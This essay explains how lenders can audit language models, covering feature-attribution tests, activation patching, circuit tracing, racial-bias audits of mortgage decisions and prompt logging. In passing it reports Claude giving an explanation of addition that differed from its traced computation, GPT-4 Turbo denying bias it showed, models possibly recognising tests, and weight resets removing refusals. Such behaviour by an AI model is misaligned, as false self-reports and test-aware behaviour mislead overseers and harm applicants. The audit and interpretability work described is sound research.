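In the second task, the language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, without the ranking, and had to name the four most important features. Four features picked at random from 24 would include 17 per cent of the right ones on average. The table gives the percentage that each language model got right, first with no examples and then with two worked examples in the prompt:

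| Language model | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20 → 52 | 21 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 → 42 | 23 → 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 18 | 10 → 20 |

Without examples, the results were close to chance or below it. GPT-4-turbo did best when given examples, but named all four features correctly for only 13 of 500 loans under the regression and 3 of 500 under XGBoost. Some of the improvement may come from repeating feature names from the examples, since each example included the correct answer for another borrower.

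Poor results were to be expected, because the prompt gave only one borrower's details and one probability, and nobody can work out a model's coefficients from those. An experienced credit analyst would also have had to guess. The language models presumably fell back on what usually matters in lending. This is dangerous for a lender, because a list of the usual reasons looks convincing even when it doesn't fit the case.

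Geng and colleagues conclude that language models can explain, in prose, rankings that a lender calculates by other means. That seems the right role for them, but the first task supports it only in part. The models copied a list of names and wrote no sentences, so the experiment didn't test whether a model writing a letter would get the direction of an effect wrong, add an unsupported cause or soften the main reason. The researchers suggest a further test in which the model receives the borrower's details together with a deliberately shuffled ranking. If the letter follows the shuffled order, the model is reporting the ranking it received. If the letter puts income back at the top, the model is replacing that ranking with reasons that merely sound plausible, and the lender can't rely on it to report the real ones.

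## What looking inside models adds

An analyst who tried every possible prompt still couldn't tell how a model reaches its decisions, because two models can give the same answer to every prompt but compute it differently.

### Same answers, different computation

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed half of their income. A ratio model divides debts by income and refuses if the result is above 0.5. A doubling model doubles the debts and refuses if the result is above the income. Ann earns £30,000 and owes £18,000. The ratio model gets 0.6, the doubling model gets £36,000, and both refuse her. The two calculations are algebraically equivalent, so the models will agree about every other applicant too. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and surrogate models use only the outputs, so they must give the same results for both models.

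An analyst with access to the internal states can tell the two models apart. Both models approve Ben, who earns £60,000 and owes £24,000. The ratio model's intermediate result for him is 0.4, and the doubling model's is £48,000. The analyst runs Ann's application again in each model, replacing her intermediate result with Ben's. The ratio model compares 0.4 with 0.5 and approves Ann. The doubling model compares £48,000 with her income of £30,000 and still refuses her.

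The difference does not help Ann, whose debts were too high for her income on either calculation. It would matter more if one model relied on a shortcut, such as counting the word "missed", and the two models agreed only on the applications the lender had tested. Evidence about the computation might then reveal the shortcut before it affected a customer.

### Copying an internal state

The swap between Ann and Ben is a simplified version of activation patching. A real language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, rather than a single labelled intermediate result.

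To find out which activations carry the missed payment to the decision, the analyst needs two versions of the loan prompt. The clean version says that the applicant missed last month's payment, and the altered version says that she paid on time. As before, the probability of "decline" is 0.92 for the first and 0.08 for the second. She then takes these steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
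2. Run the altered prompt and record the probability of "decline".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one, and let the model continue from there.
4. Record how far the probability rises, then repeat with another activation.

If one patch raises the probability from 0.08 to 0.75, it restores about 80 per cent of the difference. That activation carries enough information about the missed payment to bring back most of the refusals, even though the prompt now says the applicant paid. But the patch doesn't show how the model uses that information.

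The number of runs needed grows quickly. Patching each activation separately in a 48-layer model reading 300 tokens takes 14,400 runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that even this is incomplete, because the effects of internal components need not add up, and a full account would require testing every combination. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long prompts for the same reason.

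### Tracing a sum through Claude

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to follow a model's calculation itself. They trained a substitute for part of the model to imitate its activations and break them down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, they test it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original model.

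*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step.

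The addition example bears most directly on explanations, because the model's account of its method differed from what the researchers traced. Asked for 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But they had traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same two paths.

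Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of addition separately. They also tested the last-digit feature, which was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year of that volume is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding numbers that end in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

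No test on the prompt could have shown that the account was false. Both methods use every digit of the question, and as long as both give the right sum, changing a digit changes the answer in the same way under both.

A model that assesses loans might similarly report that it divided debts by income when it had only estimated the ratio. Most applicants would still get the right decision, but errors would be likely near the cut-off. A lender that learned of the estimate could test the model on applicants whose debts are 49 or 51 per cent of their income. Internal evidence can therefore help a lender choose which prompts to try, even if the lender never includes that evidence in a letter.

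Tracing can also add to the planted-cue experiments, where researchers have to infer a cue's influence from a changed answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude sometimes worked backwards from a hint about a hard maths problem, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

### How much of the computation tracing captures

These examples are cases where the method worked. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even in those cases the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present their findings as proof that certain mechanisms exist and do not claim that those mechanisms are typical.

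One reason is that the substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues built substitutes for an 18-layer research model and tested the largest on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. It chose the same next token as the original model half of the time. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms to make the two match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. When they gave Claude a garbled request for malicious software, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost everything in the graph for the garbled words was a correction term.

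A substitute model can match the original's outputs exactly and still work differently, as the ratio and doubling models illustrate. The researchers therefore depend on interventions in the original model. The results generally agreed with the graphs, but when the researchers made the same change to both the original and the substitute, the differences between the two models grew over successive layers.

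A bigger problem for lending is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular parts of the text. Attention is the mechanism by which a model moves information from one part of the text to another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph showed little more than that the model had taken the letter from the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A lending model that matches a rule in its system prompt to a payment record several pages later probably relies on attention in much the same way, so a graph of a loan refusal could leave out how the model made that key match.

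The graphs also show only active features. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another, and an analyst won't find the suppressed feature unless they already suspect it. A lender might want to know why an application did not go to manual review, and the reason could be a suppressed feature.

The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and a credit prompt can contain thousands.

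Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for audits, since it would quite likely miss the computation an auditor was looking for. If a bank traced a refusal and found no feature for the applicant's sex, that would be weak evidence that her sex played no part. Rerunning the application with only her sex changed would take less work and be a stronger test of that decision.

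### Work on financial text

Research in finance has used much smaller models. The openly available version of Tatsat and Shater's May 2025 paper uses GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, and Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. The two Barclays analysts say that, as far as they know, it is the first application of these methods in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* (2024) appeared ten months earlier. The trade publication Risk.net carried a version of their paper in September 2026.

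They applied patching to GPT-2 Small with short statements about finance, and found that attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in layers 8 and 10 contributed most to favouring the correct word. The printed example undermines this result. The clean prompt is a statement that if a company's revenue grows, its stock price will likely "increase", and the altered prompt differs only in ending with "decrease". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations are the same in both runs until the last word, and copying any earlier activation from one run to the other would change nothing. If the other pairs were built in the same way, the heads may have been responding to the answer word and not to the revenue. Changing "grows" to "shrinks" would have been a better test.

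The paper's other experiments use sparse autoencoders, which also break activations down into features. One is a system that flags text in loan files as biased if too large a share of the active features relate to bias. The paper gives results for five invented sentences. Three made prejudiced remarks, for instance about female entrepreneurs, and scored between 0.36 and 0.41. The other two scored 0.25 and 0.28, although one of them said only that the lender had assessed income and the debt-to-income ratio. Five sentences are far too few to set a threshold, particularly when harmless text scores 0.25.

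Even a reliable flag would show only that the text contains such language, not that the language affected a decision. To show that it did, the analysts would have to suppress the features and check whether the decision changed. They did intervene on features in a different task, rating the sentiment of financial statements. Boosting a credit-risk feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma raised the number of "very positive" statements the model rated correctly from 654 to 953. Boosting an unrelated feature for comparison would help show whether the increase depended on the feature's link to credit risk.

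Mirajkar (2025), in *Dissecting the Ledger*, studied financial arithmetic in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. He patched activations at each layer and token and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Patching layers 12 to 30 had effects at the numbers in the question, and patching layer 46 had the largest effect at the final token. He interprets the middle layers as doing the calculation and layer 46 as collecting the result.

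The effects are tiny, however. The largest patch raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.0073, less than one percentage point. Mirajkar also switched off layer 46's contribution and reports that the model's confidence in a wrong answer fell by 81.8 per cent, but that confidence was low to begin with, falling from 0.0522 to 0.0095. He gives no matching figure for correct answers. If confidence in those fell just as much, layer 46 would be important for producing any answer, and his name for it, the "Liar Layer", would be misleading.

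He then trained a simple classifier on layer 46 to detect wrong answers, using invented questions about company accounts. It was 98 per cent accurate on invented questions about share trading. That is promising for an error detector, but it doesn't support his claim that the mechanism is universal, which is based on an average over five prompts in one old model.

A more basic limitation, which Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, is that finding an important neuron or attention head doesn't always show how much a credit score affected the decision. They recommend combining internal methods with ones that treat the model as a black box. A lender that could look inside its model would therefore still need to test its prompts.

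### Learning which components matter

Newer methods avoid patching every component separately. Arora and colleagues train a ranking of all the components at once. At each training step, their algorithm picks a random number of components to protect, shifts the rest towards the states they have under an altered prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the protected ones preserve the original answer. The method came first on a public benchmark for locating important components, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

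The ranking covers neurons, attention heads and connections, so a bank couldn't use it to find which sentence of a credit file mattered. Another of their results is more relevant to firms that rent a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained to refuse some requests, and resetting 1 per cent of its weights to their values before that training removed the refusals while leaving its other abilities largely intact. A provider's update could presumably also change behaviour substantially by altering few weights. The bank's prompts would look the same, so it should repeat its prompt tests whenever the model version changes.

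### Who can look inside

The developer of a model can use all of these methods, and so can a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, if it has enough expertise. Anthropic has released its tracing tools, and the software library *circuit-tracer* produces the graphs and lets the analyst intervene on features. However, the library works only with models for which somebody has already trained the substitute parts, and Ameisen and colleagues caution that training them can be expensive.

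A bank that rents a closed model can't look inside it. Studying an open model that gives similar answers wouldn't help, because it may compute them differently.

The provider could narrow the gap by running patching experiments for its customers. The bank would send a disputed application and an altered version, and receive a report on how the model handled the difference. But the bank would have to trust the provider's account of its own product, so an independent examiner working inside the provider's systems would be more convincing. Either arrangement would require the provider to keep the old model version and handle the customer's data lawfully. Even a short prompt takes a few hours to analyse, so both would suit only a handful of cases.

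Alternatively, the provider could let customers read or suppress a few labelled features, such as those for sex or ethnicity. This would take little enough computation for routine use, but the labels can be wrong. Providers may also fear that outsiders would use this access to copy the model or get around its safeguards.

A bank can avoid depending on the provider by making the credit decision with a model it runs itself and renting a larger one only to write the letter. It could then keep the exact version used for each decision and examine it later. For lending, this seems the most practical choice at present.

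## Audits that change one detail of a loan application

A bank can find out whether an applicant's race affects a model's decisions without looking inside the model. In a paired-prompt audit, the tester makes a second version of a loan application that differs in only one detail, such as the applicant's race, sends both versions to the model many times and compares the decisions. Economists have long used a similar design on people, for example by sending employers matching CVs under different names. An employer would notice the same CV arriving twice, but a model can assess both versions of the same application because it keeps no memory between separate requests.

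### Why one pair proves little

Suppose a model approves a borderline application 80 per cent of the time, whatever race the prompt states. If a tester sends one copy labelled white and one labelled Black, the two decisions will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In half of those cases, or 16 per cent of all pairs, the model refuses only the copy labelled Black.

Now suppose race does matter, and the approval rate is 76 per cent when the applicant is labelled Black and 80 per cent with the other label. The model then refuses the Black applicant and approves the other in 19 per cent of pairs. A single pair like that is nearly as likely to come from the fair model as from the unfair one.

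The number of independent runs needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Before rounding, the squared term is 7.85, so the calculation is

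7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1824) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680

With only 100 runs of each version, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, larger than the gap, and the tester would have about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks, from about 290 of each version for a gap of 10 points to about 6,500 for a gap of 2 points.

The formula treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. That is right for repeated runs of one borderline application, but it wastes information when the tester sends many different applications, each in both versions. Most will be easy cases that the model decides the same way under either label, and only the pairs with different decisions provide evidence about the effect of race. If the model refuses only the Black applicant in 5 per cent of pairs and only the white applicant in 1 per cent, the gap is still 4 points,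 but about 290 pairs are enough to detect it.

### The mortgage study

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, first released in 2024, as the first audit of this kind in finance. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 from the records that American lenders must publish. Each prompt listed details such as the loan amount, the property value, the applicant's income and debts, and the state. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. At each score, they labelled the applicant Black in one version and white in another, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 prompts in all.

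The model had to reply with a decision and an interest rate between 3 and 10 per cent. The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0. It approved about 96 per cent of the applications labelled white and 87 per cent of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

The gap was wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, it was 13.3 percentage points in approval rates and 47 basis points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more over 30 years than a white borrower with the same profile. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when assessing loans, and its reply was that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

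Bowen and colleagues compared the gap with the effect of the credit score. A rise of 61 points in the score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points matches the effect of about 120 points of credit score. The gap in interest rates matches the effect of about 30 points.

The gap in percentage points is safer to quote than the figure of 120 credit-score points, which relies on the average effect of the score across both groups. The score mattered much more for applicants labelled Black, because the model approved nearly all white applicants whatever their score. According to the study's coefficients, a Black applicant with an average score would need just under 80 more points to close the gap. A white applicant would have to lose more than 270 points for the gap to close, although the tested scores span only 150.

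Readers may also come across a figure of 52 points. The version of July 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave 120 points for GPT-4 Turbo alone. The version of August 2025 leads with the average for all the models tested, which is about 52 points for approvals and 22 for interest rates. That average conceals large differences:

| Model | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (basis points) |
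|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | none, as it approved everyone | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 (not significant) | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | −31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | −8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3 (not significant) | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 | 35 |

A negative number in the middle column means that the model approved fewer Black applicants. Every model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the models with no significant gap in approvals. A lender that audits only approvals could therefore miss a difference in interest rates.

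When Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test three months later, under the same model name and again at a temperature of 0, the gap in approvals had grown to 13.5 points and the gap in interest rates was 44 basis points. The standard errors were about half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the increase in the approval gap. The provider may have changed something without changing the model's name. A lender should therefore repeat its audit on a schedule, not only after announced updates.

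### Whether an instruction removed the gap

When the researchers added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions, the approval gap on GPT-4 Turbo disappeared. The gap in interest rates fell from 35 to 14 basis points but remained statistically significant. Accounts of the study disagree about whether the instruction solved the problem.

Telling the model to comply with American fair lending law cut the approval gap by about 70 per cent and the interest rate gap by about 30 per cent. But the recommended rates rose for both groups, by 18 basis points for white applicants and about 7 for Black applicants. An audit report should therefore give the outcome for each group as well as the difference between them.

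The researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo, and they don't claim that either is the best wording. A lender that adds such an instruction has changed its prompt and needs to audit the new one.

### Names, neighbourhoods and newer models

A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt but may well include her name and address. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that more than 80 per cent of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white, the approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and the interest gap to 10 basis points. They also compared the cities with the highest and lowest share of Black residents in each state, and found an interest gap of 6 basis points and no significant gap in approvals. This comparison was bound to be weak, because in 12 states the two shares differed by less than 5 percentage points.

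By the formula above, detecting a gap of 1.3 percentage points at these approval rates would take about 7,600 independent runs of each version. Bowen and colleagues detected it with 3,000 because they compared each application with a copy that differed only in the changed detail.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study of real lenders, found denial gaps of 1 to 2 percentage points after controlling for observable risk factors, and unobserved risk explained at least part of those gaps. GPT-4 Turbo's gap is about the same size when only the name on the application changes, and several times larger when a race label changes. The comparison is rough because the lenders were judging different people, while the model was judging the same application with one detail changed.

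Results based on names are also harder to interpret. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024), an audit of the advice that language models give, points out that such audits rely on proxies and so provide only indirect evidence about race. A name can suggest wealth or age as well. Using many names for each group keeps the oddities of one name from determining the result, but it doesn't help if one group's names tend to suggest lower incomes.

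Bowen and colleagues tested models that were leading in 2024, and their January 2026 slides contain the same results. Newer audits have used different designs, so they can't show directly whether the gap has closed.

In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found similar approval rates and model confidence for mortgage applicants with names associated with Black Americans and with white Americans. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented applications, using 15 names from each group, to Gemma 3 12B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Software restricted the answers to approve or deny, and the researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured one over the other. This measure can detect an effect too small to change a decision.

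This study used half as many pairs as the earlier one, which may explain part of the difference in their results. An audit of decisions alone could easily miss a gap of 1.3 points in a sample that size. The models' confidence showed no gap either, which is better evidence that they treated the names alike, but these models are much smaller than the ones most banks rent.

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined the models' internal states. The average difference in these states between the two groups of names grew from layer to layer, even though the decisions did not differ. When the researchers multiplied that difference by between 5 and 40 and added it back at certain layers, nearly all the decisions flipped. Because this intervention was artificial, it shows that the information could affect a decision, not that it normally does.

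They also had a second language model revise the prompt repeatedly, and it found versions that produced a significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even without an explicit request for biased outcomes. A lender that writes its own prompts could conceivably arrive at such a version by accident, so a clean audit of one system prompt is weak evidence about the next version.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of software agents that process mortgage applications, changed the names of people who sent the applicant money. The researchers added incoming payments to the applicant's bank statement, each marked as an "ACH credit" from a named person, and checked whether the model classified the payment as coming from abroad. Across seven models, this happened for 15.7 per cent of payments from people with English names, and far more often for names from other languages. Writing Arabic,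 Hindi and Chinese names in Latin script reduced the bias to 52.9 per cent, about the same as for Spanish and French names.

ACH is the American network for transfers between banks, so the entry gave little reason to suspect a foreign source. A lender might ask an applicant to document such a payment, and she could face delays or give up before the lender decides. An audit that compares only final approvals would miss these effects.

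### An average gap and one applicant's refusal

An average gap in outcomes between applications that differ only in race is evidence of a fault in the system, so an internal validator can act on it straight away. But it doesn't show whether race changed the decision in a particular refused applicant's case.

The main figures for GPT-4 Turbo come closer to an answer than most. Out of every 100 applications, the model refused about 13 with the Black label and 4 with the white label. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, at most 4 of those 13 would have been refused under both labels, so the label must have decided at least 9. An applicant among those 13 would have good reason to suspect that race had decided her case, although she might have been refused under either label.

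The average is much less informative when the audit changes the applicant's name. The model refused nearly 10 in 100 applications under Black names and a little over 8 in 100 under white names. The name could have decided as few as one in seven of the refusals under Black names, or all of them. The published gap is consistent with either because it is only the net difference between the two refusal rates.

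An average gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. GPT-4 approved 87 per cent of applications under both labels. It may have refused the same applicants each time, or it may have refused some only when the prompt called them Black and an equal number only when it called them white. The study's data would settle this, since they contain both answers for every application. Auditors should publish how many decisions changed in each direction as well as the average gap.

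To investigate one refusal, the lender has to rerun that applicant's own file. This is the earlier leave-one-out test, except that the lender replaces a detail with a realistic alternative instead of deleting it. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 70 of 100 runs under her own name, and in 30 of 100 under names associated with another group. The name clearly affected her chances. At least 40 of every 70 refusals would not have occurred under the other names, so the probability that the name decided her actual refusal is at least 57 per cent. More runs cannot establish whether it did in her case.

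A lender's model can discriminate by race on average even when race demonstrably made no difference to a particular applicant's decision. For example, an applicant who had missed three payments might have been refused under any name. The lender and its supervisor would need to address the audit finding, but her refusal letter should still give the missed payments as the reason.

Rerunning an application under another name keeps the applicant's income, address and everything else in the file the same. If the model penalises a postcode where most residents are Black, it penalises both versions equally and the audit finds no difference. Bowen and colleagues ran a related test on 1,000 real loans, using the borrowers' actual credit scores. When the prompt didn't mention race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates that averaged 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. After the researchers adjusted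 for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the gap was about 5 basis points and no longer statistically significant. When they disclosed the borrowers' real race, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustments.

They argue that this last gap can't reflect real risk, since Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. But their estimate of the difference in those rates is imprecise. After the adjustments, the delinquency rate for Black borrowers could be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than the rate for white borrowers. The case against the model doesn't depend on this argument, because the main experiment compared identical applications.

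### How closely the tests resemble real use

The size of the gap that Bowen and colleagues found is a poor guide to the gap at any particular lender. They don't expect a bank to approve mortgages with an unmodified chatbot. Their prompt had about a dozen facts, no lending policy and no supporting documents, and the model had to answer without giving reasons. A real system might include a strict rule such as part C of the loan prompt, which would leave less room for race to affect the decision. It might also give the model long emails and account notes, which contain many more clues to who the applicant is.

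The choice of applications also affects the result. About 92 per cent of the real applications in the sample had been approved, and race made the most difference for risky loans. An audit made up mostly of easy cases will show a small average gap even if borderline applicants face a large one, so a lender should include extra borderline cases and report them separately. Invented applications can be so unrealistic that no lender would consider them, and comparing how the model treats two names on such an application is of little use. Tripathy and Buckmann, for example, chose incomes of $40,000 to $150,000 and loans of $200,000 to $1 million at random, which could pair a $1 million loan with a $40,000 income.

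A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. American lenders collect data on race but are not allowed to use it in a decision, so a line stating the applicant's race is conspicuous. Claude 3 Opus seems to have reacted to that line. It answered nearly every prompt with the white label but only 74 per cent of those with the Black label, even after up to ten attempts. When it had room to explain, it often wrote that it was uncomfortable giving a recommendation with race included as a factor. Its 9.8-point gap in approvals covers only the applications it agreed to assess. In a working system, the missing answers could mean delays that only Black applicants face, so an audit should count them as an outcome.

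On GPT-4 Turbo, the gap was much larger with an explicit label than with a name. The opposite would be expected if the model had recognised the test and hidden its bias. This is mildly reassuring about that model, but Bowen and colleagues did not test whether any model recognised the experiment, and newer models may be better at recognising one.

A lender can make its own audit harder to recognise than an academic one. It can take recent applications, change the applicant's name in every document that mentions it, and send the altered copies through the same software as real cases, with the same system prompt and retrieved records. The copies must not reach a credit bureau or trigger a letter, and the lender needs to keep every version and answer. Running two versions of 300 borderline applications ten times each would take 6,000 calls.

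## Records of deployed systems: what prompt tracing captures

In a paired-prompt audit, the lender writes the test prompts, so it knows what the model received. A complaint about a real letter is harder to investigate because the policy, the customer's account and the model may all have changed since the letter was written. The lender then depends on what its software recorded at the time.

### One trace, field by field

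Suppose the lender adds two lookups to its loan system. Before the model answers, the software fetches the customer's payment history and retrieves a passage from the lending policy on when a refused applicant can apply again. The model declines the application and drafts the letter, an employee edits the draft, and a loan officer approves it. A full trace of this invented case might contain:

| Field | Entry |
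|---|---|
| Template | "Refusal letter", version 12, including the rule against recent missed payments |
| Customer data | Income down 15 per cent; one payment missed last month |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, passage 14, January 2025 edition, relevance score 0.87 |
| Model and settings | Model name requested, exact version that answered, length limit, temperature |
| Tool calls | Request for 12 months of payment history; result: one missed payment |
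| Output | "Decline" and the full draft letter |
| Human edits | Employee deleted "Your income has also fallen" |
| Approval | Loan officer's staff number, 14 September 2026, 10:41 |

A prompt template is the fixed text into which the software inserts each customer's details. If a lender added a rule about missed payments in version 12, an auditor who finds only the template's name, "Refusal letter", can't tell whether the model was given that rule. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for logging software, has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, human edits or approval, so a lender has to add those itself. *Prompt—Centric Observability* (Bollikonda, 2025) proposes a trace that includes the template version and the decision to release, rewrite, redact or escalate each answer.

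The trace should hold the customer data as the model received it, not a link to the customer's account. If the bank later corrects a missed payment recorded by mistake, the link will lead to a clean record that doesn't explain the refusal. Document identifiers have the same problem. OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but not its text or edition. If the bank saves every new edition of its policy under the same identifier, anyone who looks it up will find the current policy instead of the one in the prompt.

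Traces have separate fields for the model that the software requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". A lender that logs only the requested name may not know later which version made the decision. Another field records why the model stopped writing. If it reached the length limit, a letter to the customer may be missing its last paragraph, which could be the one that explains how to appeal.

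The employee's edit changed the stated reasons. Without the draft, the model would appear to have given the missed payment as its only reason. Anyone comparing the model's stated reasons with the results of impact analysis therefore needs the draft as well as the letter that went out.

Firms must opt in to recording much of this information. OpenTelemetry recommends that logging software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Retrieved documents and the contents of tool calls are also optional. A firm that switches on tracing without changing these defaults could find, when a customer complains a year later, that it logged the model's name and the number of tokens but not the prompt.

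### Finding the source of a wrong sentence

The letter in this case contains the sentence "You can apply again after 12 months." In March 2026 the lender had cut the waiting period to six months, so an applicant who trusts the letter will wait twice as long as she needs to. With a full trace, the lender can investigate in four steps:

1. Compare the letter with the model's draft. The sentence is in both, so the employee didn't add it.
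2. Search the whole prompt for the claim, including variants such as "one year". It appears only in the retrieved policy passage.
3. Check the edition. The passage comes from January 2025, and the lender replaced that edition in March 2026.
4. Find out why the software retrieved it. The lender had published the new policy without removing the old one from the search index.

These steps show that an outdated policy was in the prompt, that the model's draft contained the outdated rule, and that two employees let it through. The lender can remove the old edition from the index immediately, whether or not it influenced the draft.

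Trace records don't establish that the passage caused the sentence. The model might have written "twelve months" without the passage, because that is a common-sense length for a waiting period and may have appeared in other lenders' letters in the training data. Some trace designs make this gap easy to miss. Bollikonda's sample code logs both the passages that the software offered and those that a draft "used", but it takes the second list from the record of the draft and doesn't test whether the draft would have been different without those passages.

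To find out, the lender has to rerun the case without the old passage. It can also try the current passage, which shows whether the planned repair would work. Suppose it produces 100 letters from each version of the prompt:

| Policy passage in the prompt | Letters with "12 months" | Letters with "six months" | Letters with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 31 | 22 | 47 |
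| Current edition | 2 | 95 | 3 |

The old passage clearly made the error more likely. Without it, at least 65 of every 96 wrong letters would have given the right period or none, so the chance that it caused the error in this applicant's letter is at least 68 per cent. The other rows show that deleting the old edition without supplying the new one would leave the wrong period in almost a third of letters, while supplying the current edition would nearly eliminate the error.

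If removing the passage had changed nothing, the lender would need to look for a second source, such as a sample letter in the template. A search for the exact words could miss a source that expressed the period differently.

The fourth step depends on knowing why the search returned a particular passage, and a relevance score of 0.87 explains little about that. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tests a search method that records its route through a graph of companies, filings and pages. The record lists the names it matched, the links it followed and the candidates it rejected, with the threshold for each rejection.

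On 145 questions about company filings, the system scored 0.515 for citing the right sources, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missing citations. An ordinary keyword search scored about 0.46. Two keyword methods retrieved passages about the wrong company 17 to 20 per cent of the time, but the graph search retrieved none. For a lender, the equivalent error would be putting another customer's record in the prompt.

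The answers were no better. Every method that retrieved documents answered only 10 to 12 per cent of the questions correctly, so a firm could have a good record of how it reached a wrong answer. Lunyakin also acknowledges that when more passages qualify than the model is allowed to receive, the record counts those left out but doesn't list them. In the letter case, the current policy could be one of those passages.

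Sometimes the prompt contains no source for a claim in the output. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that invents a past bankruptcy when summarising a loan application, which leads to an unfair refusal. A search of the application would show no mention of a bankruptcy. But if one call to the model writes the summary and another makes the decision, the second call's prompt will contain the bankruptcy, and a lender that logs only that call could mistake the invention for a customer record. The trace therefore has to link every call in a case, including those that would result from Hsu's proposal to split a task into fixed prompts.

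### Responsibility for a chatbot's answer

A firm can be liable for a wrong message even if nobody knows why its system produced it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied for the reduction and was turned down.

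Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's reply. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The passenger used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had answered in November 2022. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the decision does not depend on whether it was a language model. The tribunal needed to find only that the answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the passenger had reasonably relied on it.

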